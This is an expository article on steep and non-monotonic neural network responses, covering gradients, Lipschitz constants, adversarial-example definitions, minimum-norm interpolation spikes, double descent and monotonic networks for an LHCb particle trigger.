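# Steep and Non-Monotonic Responses in Neural Networks: Sparse Data, Exploding Gradients and Adversarial Vulnerability

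## Terms and quantities for describing a network's response

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs come close to known answers, or labels, on a collection of examples. The network's response is how its output changes as its input changes. The labels roughly fix the output at the training inputs. Elsewhere, the response depends on which of many possible functions training produced, and that function can fit the data well yet be very steep or fall where it should rise. Discussions of the problem often conflate three things that can each occur without the others: sparse training data, *exploding gradients* (derivatives that grow as a deep network multiplies them layer by layer) and *adversarial vulnerability* (wrong outputs after tiny, deliberate changes to the input).

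Kitouni, Nolte and Williams give a simple example of a bad response in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). They trained ordinary networks on noisy samples of log(x), which always rises, leaving out data between two sampled regions of the x-axis in one setting and past one end in another. Where there were data, the fitted curves followed the points too closely, rising and falling with the noise instead of rising steadily like the logarithm. Where there were no data, the curves' behavior was "highly undesirable and in some cases unpredictable".

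This also happens with models other than neural networks. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, fit 18 data points with weighted sums of fixed functions. With 18 functions, the curve passes through every point but swings wildly in between. With 40 functions and the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, the curve stays near the true function. Both curves have zero training error, so we can't use it to tell which is closer to the true function.

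### The network and its two gradients

A layered (or feedforward) network is a composition of simpler functions, one per layer:

$$f = h^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ h^{(2)} \circ h^{(1)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)}(z) = \rho\big(W^{(\ell)} z + b^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Layer $\ell$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, adds a vector $b^{(\ell)}$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\rho$, the activation, to each entry. The last layer usually omits $\rho$. One of the most popular activations is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

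$$\rho(t) = \max\{t, 0\}.$$

A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear. With a single input, its graph is a chain of straight segments joined at kinks. In a small demonstration, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) to evenly spaced points on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The data determine where the kinks go. There are no data outside the interval to produce further kinks, so the last segment continues indefinitely in a straight line while $x^2$ curves away from it.

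For a network with one output and $d$ inputs, the *input gradient* collects the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs:

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\Big).$$

A small input change $\delta$ changes the output by about $\nabla_x f(x) \cdot \delta$. In a ReLU network, this approximation is exact until the input crosses a kink, where a ReLU switches on or off.

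The *parameter gradient* is a different object. Write $\theta$ for all the weights and biases together and $\ell$ for the loss, which measures the error on one example. Then over $m$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ the parameter gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Training moves $\theta$ a small step against this gradient, over and over.

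People call both the input gradient and the parameter gradient "the gradient", which causes much confusion. A network with a single weight shows the difference. Let $f(x) = wx$ with squared loss $(wx - y)^2$. The input gradient is $w$ and the parameter gradient is $2x(wx - y)$. If the only training example is $x = 0.001$, $y = 1$, then $w = 1000$ fits it exactly. The parameter gradient is zero, so training leaves $w$ unchanged, but the response has slope 1000. If instead $w = 0$ and the example is $x = 100$, $y = 100$, the response is flat but the parameter gradient is −20,000. The size of the parameter gradient during training is therefore no evidence of how steep the response is.

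### Slope at a point and slope over a region

Most classifiers have several outputs, one score per class. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of all their derivatives with respect to the inputs, and its largest singular value is the steepest local slope:

$$J(x) = \Big[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\Big]_{ij}, \qquad \|J(x)\|_2 = \max_{\|v\|_2 = 1} \|J(x)\,v\|_2.$$

The Jacobian's largest singular value is the factor by which the network stretches a tiny input change in the direction it stretches most. For example, a Jacobian with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a largest singular value of 10, although it stretches only one direction tenfold and shrinks the other tenfold.

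A ReLU network has no Jacobian at a kink. The usual remedy, which *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) also uses, is a generalized derivative, which can be a set of values. For a single ReLU at zero, the set contains every slope from 0 to 1.

The *Lipschitz constant* measures steepness over a region $\Omega$ instead of at a point:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f; \Omega) = \sup_{u \neq v \,\in\, \Omega} \frac{\|f(u) - f(v)\|_2}{\|u - v\|_2}.$$

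It is global when $\Omega$ is the whole input domain and local when $\Omega$ is a small region, typically a ball around one input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, link this to the gradient: for one output, on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the constant equals the largest norm of the input gradient. With several outputs the largest singular value of the Jacobian takes the gradient's place, and *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) states the result in that form:

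$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_x \|J(x)\|_2,$$

where the supremum skips the kinks.

A function's Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the region considered. For $x^2$, it is 6 between −3 and 3 and 0.2 between −0.1 and 0.1, but there is no finite constant on the whole line. Luo and colleagues point out that dot-product self-attention, the core operation of the transformers behind today's language models, also usually has no finite global constant, because its slope can grow with the size of the input. Even where a global constant exists, it is typically too loose to describe what happens near a given input, which is why *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses the local one.

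*ExLipBaB* (2026) warns against confusing a local Lipschitz constant, a numerical bound on a function's steepness over a stated region, with the property of being locally Lipschitz. A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighborhood on which the function has a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, $x^2$ is locally Lipschitz everywhere, but the label doesn't indicate how steep it is.

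### Steep is one fault, non-monotonic another

A network is *monotonic* (here, non-decreasing) in input $i$ if raising that input alone never lowers the output:

$$f(x + t\,e_i) \geq f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } t > 0,$$

where $e_i$ is the unit step in input $i$. Kinks aside, this is the same as requiring $\partial f / \partial x_i \geq 0$ everywhere. The non-increasing case just reverses the sign.

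Two tiny ReLU networks, each with one input and two hidden units, show that this has little to do with steepness:

$$a(x) = 1000\,\rho(x) - 1000\,\rho(x - 0.001), \qquad b(x) = 0.1\,\rho(x) - 0.2\,\rho(x - 1).$$

Network $a$ is zero up to $x = 0$, rises linearly to 1 at $x = 0.001$, and stays there. It never decreases, but it is steep, with a Lipschitz constant of 1000. Network $b$ has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.1, but it is not monotonic because it rises at slope 0.1 until $x = 1$ and then falls at the same rate.

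Suppose $x$ is a borrower's income and the output is a credit score. Under $a$, more income never lowers the score, but two borrowers with nearly the same income can get scores at opposite ends of the scale. Under $b$, borrowers with similar incomes always get similar scores, but above a certain income, earning more lowers the score. A limit on the slope would correct $a$ but not $b$, and a monotonicity constraint would correct $b$ but not $a$.

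### Two senses of "sparsely sampled"

A *sparsely sampled region* is a part of the input space with few or no training examples. The gap in the logarithm experiment is the obvious kind, with data on both sides and none in the middle. More examples of the same sort, taken from the gap, would fill it.

The other kind is a direction in which the data do not vary at all. Petersen and Zech construct a case where all the data lie on one line, and it is easy to follow with numbers put in. Let there be two inputs. In the data, $x_2$ is always 0, $x_1$ lies anywhere between −1 and 1 except at 0, and the true class is the sign of $x_1$. Take the classifier whose score is

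$$f(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2,$$

and whose predicted class is the sign of the score. It is right on every data point, since with $x_2 = 0$ only the first term remains. But the data have no bearing on the weight 0.9. Any other number would have fitted equally well. At the point (0.5, 0) the score is 0.05. Lower $x_2$ by 0.06 and the score becomes −0.004, so the predicted class flips, although $x_1$, which decides the true class, has not moved. Along the line of the data, a flip would take a step of more than 0.5.

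No amount of extra data from the same line helps with this. Real data rarely lie on a straight line, but they may lie on or near a lower-dimensional curved set, which researchers call the *data manifold*. Directions that lead away from it are *off-manifold*.

In high dimensions emptiness is the normal condition. Divide each input axis into ten bins. One input gives 10 cells, two give 100, and $d$ inputs give

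$$10^d \text{ cells}.$$

With 100 inputs, covering a unit region at a resolution of one tenth takes $10^{100}$ cells (Chen, 2026, in *Cursive*). *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an example with a finer spacing of 0.01, at which 100 points cover an interval but a five-dimensional cube needs $10^{10}$. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Even with only two bins per pixel, dark and light, there are $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$, and the training images can occupy at most 60,000 of them.

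This count is arguably unfair, because images of digits don't spread out over the whole cube. Chen grants that structure in the data can greatly reduce the burden, but adds that finite samples may still leave regions that matter for the task thinly covered. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) uses a different measure, which is whether a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. To keep a constant chance of this, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, even if fewer variables would suffice to describe the data manifold. For example, a wire coiled through a room is one-dimensional, but the smallest flat subspace containing it has three dimensions. In the paper's experiments, current test images all fell outside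 the hull, both as raw pixels and in several learned representations.

That result also shows that sparse sampling proves little by itself. It leaves a network's response unconstrained, but the response may still be good. Ordinary networks do very well on test images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a median accuracy of 99.44% for the ten best networks trained without any defense against attack.

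### Adversarial examples, margins and perturbation sizes

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network gives a wrong output; the name goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Petersen and Zech give a precise definition. Let $h(x)$ be the network's predicted class and $g(x)$ the true class, which stands for how a person would classify the input. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example to $x$ at perturbation size $\varepsilon$ if

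$$\|x' - x\| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad g(x') = g(x) \neq 0, \qquad h(x) = g(x), \qquad h(x') \neq g(x').$$

The value $g = 0$ is for meaningless inputs such as pure noise. The condition on $g$ excludes changes that alter what the input shows. If the change turns a picture of a panda into one of a wombat, a network that outputs "wombat" has made no mistake. The network must also have classified the original correctly, so an ordinary misclassified test image doesn't count.

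By this definition the two-input classifier above has an adversarial example at size 0.06, and its slope is only about 0.91 everywhere. What makes it fragile is that its score at (0.5, 0) was barely above zero to begin with. The *margin* captures this. It is the gap between the score of the predicted class $c$ and that of its nearest rival:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x).$$

For a classifier that has a single score and decides by its sign, the margin is simply $|f(x)|$, here 0.05.

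A perturbation size means nothing until one says how to measure it. Two measures dominate, the largest change to any single coordinate and the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 per coordinate or 0.5 in Euclidean length, and *VanillaBench* compares networks at both. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, *VanillaBench* uses a limit of 4/255 per coordinate.

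These limits allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors). Shifting every number by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Under the Euclidean limit, an attacker could move a single number by half its range, which the per-coordinate limit forbids, or shift all the numbers equally by only about 2.3/255. A network that withstands one kind of attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

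### Three questions

The problem splits into three questions. How do irregular shapes arise in a function that fits its data? How does depth amplify a small change to the input, given that a layered network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians? When does either of these make a network vulnerable to attack? The two-input classifier is one reason to treat these questions separately. It has a single layer, no gap along its data and a slope below 1, yet a step of 0.06 is enough to change its answer.

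## What a network does between and beyond its training points

A wide enough ReLU network can trace almost any shape between two neighboring training points on the x-axis and still pass through both. The shape depends on the functions the architecture can produce, the initial weights, and whatever favors one exact fit over another, usually a bias towards small weights.

A linear model shows how much the starting weights can matter. Let $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with a single training example at $x = (1, 1)$ and label 2. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit it. The parameter gradient always points along $(1, 1)$, so gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount. Starting from $(0, 0)$, it ends at $(1, 1)$, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Starting from $(10, -10)$, it ends at $(11, -9)$. Both models have zero training error, but at the input $(1, 0)$ the first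 predicts 1 and the second predicts 11. In linear regression generally, gradient descent from near zero selects the minimum-norm solution (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

With ReLU networks, the link between training and small weights is looser. Practitioners often make the bias towards small weights explicit by adding *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared weights. Without the penalty, theorems connect gradient descent to small weights for classification, but *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) describes the regression case as not well understood. In some constructed examples, gradient descent favors something else. Minimum-norm interpolation, the exact fit with the smallest weights, is thus an idealization of what training does, but mathematicians have worked out exactly what it looks like for networks with one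 input and one hidden layer.

### The cost of a kink

Take a network with one input, one hidden layer of any width, and an extra linear term:

$$f(x) = a_0 x + b_0 + \sum_j a_j\, \rho(w_j x + b_j).$$

Among all such networks that pass through every training point, we choose the one with the smallest $\tfrac12 \sum_j (a_j^2 + w_j^2 + b_j^2)$. Leaving the linear term $a_0 x + b_0$ out of the sum simplifies the mathematics and rarely changes the solution.

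To see what this picks, look at a single hidden unit. Its kink sits at $\tau = -b/w$, where the slope changes by $|aw|$. Dividing $a$ by a positive number $c$ and multiplying $w$ and $b$ by $c$ leaves the function as it was, so the smallest weights for this unit come from the best choice of $c$:

$$\min_{c>0}\ \tfrac12\Big(\frac{a^2}{c^2} + c^2 (w^2 + b^2)\Big) = |a|\sqrt{w^2 + b^2} = |aw|\,\sqrt{1 + \tau^2}.$$

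Each kink costs its change in slope times a factor that grows slowly with distance from zero. Adding up the kinks gives the formula that Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove for any Lipschitz function of one input:

$$R(f) = \int \sqrt{1 + x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx.$$

For a piecewise linear function, $f''$ is zero except at the kinks, so the integral is the sum of the sizes of the slope changes there. A straight piece adds nothing to the integral, however steep it is. Keeping the weights small therefore penalizes bending but not steepness, which causes the failure in the example below.

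*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) had already studied a version of the problem that leaves the biases $b_j$ out of the norm. This removes the factor $\sqrt{1 + x^2}$, so a kink's contribution to the norm no longer depends on its position. Boursier and Flammarion show that the factor makes the solution unique, with at most one kink between each pair of neighboring training points. Without it, there can be solutions with the same minimum norm but infinitely many kinks. They also trained networks of 200 hidden units with a small penalty on the weights. When the penalty included the biases, the fitted curve had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When it left them out, the kinks of the individual units were scattered and the curve had a clear additional bend.

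### A spike in a gap

Suppose there are four training points: (0.40, 1), (0.41, 0), (0.59, 0) and (0.60, 1). They form two close pairs with a gap of 0.18 between them. Connecting the points with straight lines predicts 0 throughout the gap.

The minimum-norm network does something else. The left pair forces a slope of −100 and the right pair a slope of +100, so somewhere in between the slope has to rise by 200. Connecting the dots does this with two kinks of 100 each, at 0.41 and 0.59. The alternative is to let both steep lines run on into the gap until they meet at 0.50, which takes a single kink of 200:

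$$100\sqrt{1 + 0.41^2} + 100\sqrt{1 + 0.59^2} \approx 224.2, \qquad 200\sqrt{1 + 0.50^2} \approx 223.6.$$

The single kink is cheaper. It also beats any other set of upward kinks in the gap. To pass through both inner points, such kinks must have an average position of 0.50 (weighting each by its change in slope), and because $\sqrt{1 + x^2}$ curves upward, spreading them around that average only adds to the cost. So the fit is a V, and in the middle of the gap it predicts

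$$f(0.50) = 1 - 100 \times (0.50 - 0.40) = -9,$$

although every label is 0 or 1.

The penalties of the two fits differ by only about a quarter of one percent, and they are equal, at exactly 200, when the norm leaves out the biases. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the solutions in that case. Across this gap, every convex piecewise linear curve between the V and the flat line has the same penalty, so the prediction at 0.50 could be anything from −9 to 0. The penalty does not discourage the spike in either case. Joshi and colleagues add that other researchers have seen such spikes in networks trained by gradient descent.

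The depth of the dip follows from where the two lines meet. If the gap has width $G$ and the lines enter it with slopes $-s_1$ and $+s_2$, the dip below the inner points is

$$D = G\,\frac{s_1 s_2}{s_1 + s_2},$$

or simply $sG/2$ when both slopes have size $s$. It grows in proportion to the width of the gap and to the slope of the close pairs:

| Spacing within each pair | Slope | Width of gap | Prediction in the middle |
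|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.18 | −9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.36 | −18 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.18 | −4.5 |
| 0.18 | 5.6 | 0.18 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the four points are evenly spaced and the dip is only half the difference between the labels. A deep dip also requires both lines to be steep. If the outer right-hand point moves from 0.60 to 1.59, the right-hand slope falls to 1 and the dip shrinks from 9 to about 0.18.

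### Noise and uneven spacing

A gap in the data does little harm by itself here. If the labels are exact values of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, no line between neighboring points is steeper than $L$, and Hanin proves that the minimum-norm fit is no steeper either. Its error at any input between the data is at most $2L$ times the distance to the nearest training point. For $L = 1$ and a gap of 0.18, that is at most 0.18 in the middle. The four points above could come without noise only from a function that has slopes of 100. If the true function is 0 everywhere and the two labels of 1 are noise, the −9 is entirely an artifact.

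How often such artifacts occur, and how bad they are, is the subject of Joshi and colleagues. In their setting the inputs fall at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, and each label is the value of a Lipschitz function $f^*$ plus independent noise. The network is the minimum-norm one, so it fits the noise exactly. They measure its error on new data by

$$\mathcal{L}_p(f) = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - y|^p,$$

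which is the mean absolute error for $p = 1$ and the mean squared error for $p = 2$. A larger $p$ gives more weight to rare large errors.

The answer depends on $p$. For $p$ from 1 up to but not including 2, the error stays within a constant multiple of the error that $f^*$ itself makes because of the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_p(\hat f) \leq \frac{C}{2 - p}\,\mathcal{L}_p(f^*),$$

with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of training points grows. For $p$ of 2 or more, the error grows beyond any bound, which they prove for the simplest case of $f^* = 0$ with Gaussian noise. So for the very same fits, the mean absolute error stays moderate while the mean squared error diverges, and more data makes the latter worse.

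The threshold at 2 comes from the spacing of random points. In a gap of width $\ell$, with spacings $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ to either side, a spike has a height of about $\ell / \max(\ell', \ell'')$, because the less steep line limits it. A very tall spike thus needs two very small spacings at once. The chance that both are below a fraction $t$ of the typical spacing is about $t^2$, so the average of the $p$th power of the height behaves like

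$$\int_0^1 t^{-p} \cdot 2t\,dt = \frac{2}{2 - p},$$

which is finite only for $p < 2$. The same factor $1/(2-p)$ appears in the bound.

At either end of the data, a single small spacing can cause a large error, because the fit continues the line through the outermost two points. A few training sets therefore have errors so large that the average over all possible training sets is infinite, even for $p$ between 1 and 2. The bound still holds for almost any large training set.

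If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid and the noise is as before, the error stays bounded for every $p$. No two points are unusually close, so a spike can at most double the height the fit would have had without it. Connecting neighboring points with straight lines, and keeping the fit constant past the two end points, also keeps the error bounded for every $p$, even when the inputs are placed randomly.

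Divergence therefore requires noisy labels, unevenly spaced training points, and a network that fits the noise exactly and extends steep lines into the gaps. Joshi and colleagues note that if training instead balances the error on the data against the size of the weights, the fit converges to the true function under mild assumptions.

### When only the sign counts

In classification, the height of a spike matters little because the class depends only on the sign of the score. A dip to −9 misclassifies the same inputs as a dip to −0.5 if both are negative over the same stretch. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, study a simple case in which every input belongs to class +1, but a randomly chosen share $q$ of the training labels is −1, and a two-layer ReLU network fits all the labels. The overfitting is *benign* if the share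 of new inputs that the network puts in class −1 tends to zero, *catastrophic* if it tends to one half, which is no better than guessing, and *tempered* if it falls in between.

With a single input, the overfitting is tempered. When training ends at a local minimum of the weight norm, the score rises linearly from −1 at a mislabeled point to +1 at the correctly labeled neighbor on each side. It crosses zero halfway, so half of each segment gets the wrong class, and the total error is proportional to $q$. Under a weaker assumption about where training ends, Kornowski and colleagues show only that the error lies between constant multiples of $q^5$ and $\sqrt{q}$, but the overfitting is still tempered.

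In high dimensions the overfitting becomes benign, although the data are far sparser. The proof assumes more input dimensions than roughly the square of the number of training points, a small enough $q$, and weights close to the smallest possible. Random points in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a hidden unit that responds to one training point barely responds to the others. Fitting each +1 point separately would take more weight than using the bias terms to make the output positive nearly everywhere and then correcting it at the few mislabeled points. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all of the training points, so these corrections barely affect it and the output stays positive.

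This depends on the architecture. Without bias terms, the network has no default output, and one with two hidden units misclassifies at least half of all inputs if the training set contains even one −1 label. It also depends on the target function being constant, and Kornowski and colleagues leave other target functions open. At intermediate input dimensions, their experiments with 500 and 2,000 training points show a gradual change from tempered to benign overfitting as the dimension rises, but with $q$ near one half the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions. Changing the number of hidden units from 50 to 3,000 made little difference. For deeper networks, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for classifiers with binary weights, without requiring the input dimension to be very low or very high.

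### Input slope and model size

Theory explains less about large image classifiers than about networks with one input and one hidden layer. Experiments show, however, that the steepness of these classifiers varies with their size in a regular way.

The *interpolation threshold* is the smallest size at which a network fits every training label. As networks grow, the test error often falls, rises to a peak near the threshold, and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Petersen and Zech's two curves follow this pattern. The wild one had exactly as many functions as data points, and the calmer one had more than twice as many.

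A small example shows the problem with the threshold, where a model has just enough weights to fit its training data exactly. Suppose two training examples have almost the same features, (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), but noise has given them different labels, 1 and 0. The only two-weight linear model that fits both has $w = (101, -100)$. Adding a third feature, equal to 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, allows many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights is about $(0.25, 0.25, 0.50)$. The extra weight makes a fit with small weights possible, but something still has to select it, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalize better.

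Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, looked for the same pattern in the input slope. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets (deep networks with shortcuts around groups of layers) of many widths on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed and without weight decay or other explicit regularization. They measured the slope as the root mean square, over the training images, of the Jacobian's largest singular value. The slope rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, closely following the test error. Vision transformers showed the same pattern.

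Gamba and colleagues also tracked the slope during training. All of the networks started out nearly flat, because their initial weights were small, and became steeper as they fitted the data. The smallest networks soon stopped improving, and their slope leveled off. Those near the threshold took a long time to fit the last labels, and their slope kept rising throughout. The widest networks fitted all the labels quickly and then steepened slowly. In most layers, the wide networks' weights also moved less from their starting values, relative to their size, than the weights of networks at the threshold. Gamba and colleagues take this to mean that a large network can fit the data while staying close to the simple function it started as. Initialization would then play much the same role in deep networks as in the two-weight example.

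*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, measured how sharply the loss changed as more and more fine detail was removed from each training image. Near the threshold, the loss changed sharply, most of all around mislabeled images. In the largest networks, it changed smoothly around both correctly labeled and mislabeled images, and these networks confidently gave the wrong label over a wide neighborhood of each mislabeled one. This differs from the usual picture of a harmless fit to noise in low-dimensional regression, where the curve has a narrow spike at each bad label and stays close to the truth elsewhere.

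A smooth response need not be correct. In one experiment, 80% of the training labels were changed in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the other classes were left untouched. Larger networks became smoother around all of the training images. Test error showed double descent on the untouched classes, but the second descent disappeared on the corrupted ones. Networks trained on entirely random labels also became smoother past the threshold, although their accuracy was no better than chance.

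These are averages over inputs at or near real images, and Gamba and colleagues point out that random sampling of this kind is unlikely to hit the directions an attacker would look for. The pattern also lacks a full explanation. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive double descent rigorously for linear regression and some related models, but not for nonlinear deep networks. The results agree with the "law of robustness", a theorem that a model needs many parameters to interpolate noisy data smoothly.

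### Why many fits stay smooth

The step size of gradient descent also limits how irregular a fit can be. Near a minimum, the loss along any one direction looks like $\tfrac12 \lambda \theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is its curvature. A step of size $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)\theta$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, so gradient descent with a fixed step size can only settle at a minimum where the curvature is no greater than $2/\eta$ in any direction.

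Flatness in the weights turns out to imply smoothness in the input, at least for one input and one hidden layer. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove that, at any such resting point with a low enough training error,

$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac12 + \text{a term that grows with the noise}.$$

The weighting function $g(x)$ depends only on where the data lie. It is large in the middle of the data and shrinks towards the ends. The effect is nearly the same as penalising large network weights, although training includes no such penalty. Larger step sizes force smoother functions, and in experiments the fitted curves had fewer kinks as the step size grew.

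This limits what the minimum-norm results say about practice. Take $n$ evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise. Any function that fits all of them has to bend so much that the left-hand side grows like $n^2$. Qiao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't settle on an exact fit unless its step size shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$. With ordinary step sizes it ends up at a smoother curve that misses some of the noise, and the spikes of the exact fit never fully form. (Very large steps have their own cost, since training may then diverge or leave a curve too smooth to follow the truth.)

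*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) finds the same smoothing effect in networks with several inputs. But the protection it gives weakens as the number of inputs grows, as Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. In high dimensions, it is easy to find a direction in which only a handful of training points lie farther out than the rest. A hidden unit that switches on only for those points can have very large weights without adding much to the curvature of the loss, because the loss averages over all of the data. The minimum still counts as flat, even though the function is very irregular near the edge of the data. They call this "neural shattering". In one of their experiments, the mean squared error was about 1.1 for networks trained with large steps alone and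 about 0.06 with weight decay.

Another reason for smooth fits is that networks tend to pick up slow variations before fast ones, a tendency that goes by the name of *spectral bias*. Part of it follows from the cost of kinks. A wave $A \sin(kx)$ has second derivative $-Ak^2 \sin(kx)$, so over a stretch of length $2\pi$ it adds

$$\int_0^{2\pi} |A k^2 \sin(kx)|\,dx = 4Ak^2$$

to the unweighted cost. Ten times the frequency costs a hundred times as much for the same height. Where a slow curve and a fast one both fit the data, small weights favor the slow one.

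The fit also depends on training time. In a very wide network, training behaves almost like linear regression, and each step multiplies the error in each component of the target by a fixed factor $1 - \eta\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is typically smaller for faster waves. If the factor is 0.9 for a slow wave and 0.999 for a fast one, then after 50 steps 0.5% of the slow error remains and 95% of the fast error. Label noise that differs from one point to the next is mostly fast variation, so the network fits it late, and stopping early leaves much of it out. The image experiments of Gamba and colleagues are consistent with this, although they didn't measure frequency. Their small networks fitted mostly the correctly labeled images and almost none of the changed labels.

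A network can still produce a spike, because spectral bias favors slowly varying functions only when they also fit the data. In the four-point example, every exact fit has slopes of 100. Once the network has fitted the two close pairs, the V is no harder to produce than the flat line.

### Beyond the outermost points

Past the last training point, the minimum-norm fit continues straight because there is no second line to meet. In the four-point example, the predictions there are worse than in the gap. The left-hand line has slope −100, so the network predicts $1 + 100 \times 0.40 = 41$ at $x = 0$ and, by symmetry, 41 at $x = 1$. If the outermost two points are close together and their labels are noisy, the noise can determine even whether the line slopes up or down.

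The step size does little to limit sharp bends near the ends of the data, because the weight $g(x)$ in the bound of Qiao and colleagues falls off there. Liang and colleagues locate the irregular behavior in higher dimensions in the same region. The slope with which a network extrapolates beyond the data is therefore among the least constrained parts of the fit.

Deep ReLU networks also become linear far enough out. Each one divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. A straight path away from the data can cross only finitely many boundaries, and after the last one it stays in a single region forever. The slope out there has a simple form. Follow the direction $v$ to a distance $t$, and

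$$\frac{f(tv)}{t} \to f_0(v) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $f_0$ is the same network with all its biases set to zero. At a great distance the biases are too small to matter, and the weights alone determine whether the output rises or falls. This holds for networks built only from linear maps and ReLUs. Layers that rescale their own input, as many modern designs include, can break the pattern.

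A straight line is a poor continuation of most functions, not only of $x^2$, and it can even head downward where the true function keeps rising. For classifiers there is a further problem, because a common way of turning scores into probabilities depends on the differences between them. If one class's score grows like $2t$ and its only rival's like $t$, the first class gets a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

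which is 73% at $t = 1$ and above 99.99% at $t = 10$. The network becomes more certain the further the input is from anything in its training data.

Far from the training data, the steepness of real networks again depends partly on their size. Gamba and colleagues fed their convolutional networks and ResNets random noise that looked nothing like the training images. The slope still peaked at the interpolation threshold and was lower for wider networks. With a gentler slope, the output changes more slowly, but over a long enough distance it still moves arbitrarily far.

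## Non-monotonic responses and how to rule them out

Sometimes we know before seeing any data which way a response should go. More rooms shouldn't lower the predicted price of a house, and more prior convictions shouldn't lower a predicted risk of reoffending. This knowledge helps most where examples are scarce, because noise there can affect whether an ordinary network's output rises or falls.

The logarithm experiment in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* shows how strong that dependence can be. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams made the noise grow with x and trained each model ten times from different random starting weights. Past the last training point, the noise in the last one or two points largely determined the unconstrained networks' predictions, much as in the minimum-norm fit, so a curve could turn down. The curves were even less predictable in the gap.

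On the same data, the curves fitted by networks with a built-in monotonicity constraint and a slope limit always rose, even where the last few points suggested a fall. Strong regularization might also have smoothed the unconstrained curves, but it would not have guaranteed that they rose.

With a single input, it is easy to see what the constraint does in a gap. If $u$ and $v$ are the training inputs on either side, a non-decreasing $f$ satisfies

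$$f(u) \leq f(x) \leq f(v) \quad \text{for } u \leq x \leq v,$$

so a spike far outside the range of the neighboring predictions is impossible. Past the last point, monotonicity gives only a floor. The prediction can't fall below its last value, but it can rise as fast as it likes unless something else limits the slope.

### A particle trigger that rejected long-lived particles

Kitouni and colleagues developed their method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The collider produces far more data than anyone can store, so a *trigger* selects in real time which collisions to keep. Part of its job is to find particles containing a beauty or charm quark. These typically travel about a centimeter before they decay, so the trigger looks for pairs of tracks that start from a common point some distance from the collision. The two most useful features are that distance (measured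 relative to its uncertainty) and the tracks' momentum perpendicular to the beam. The physicists wanted the trigger to be more likely to keep an event when either value is larger.

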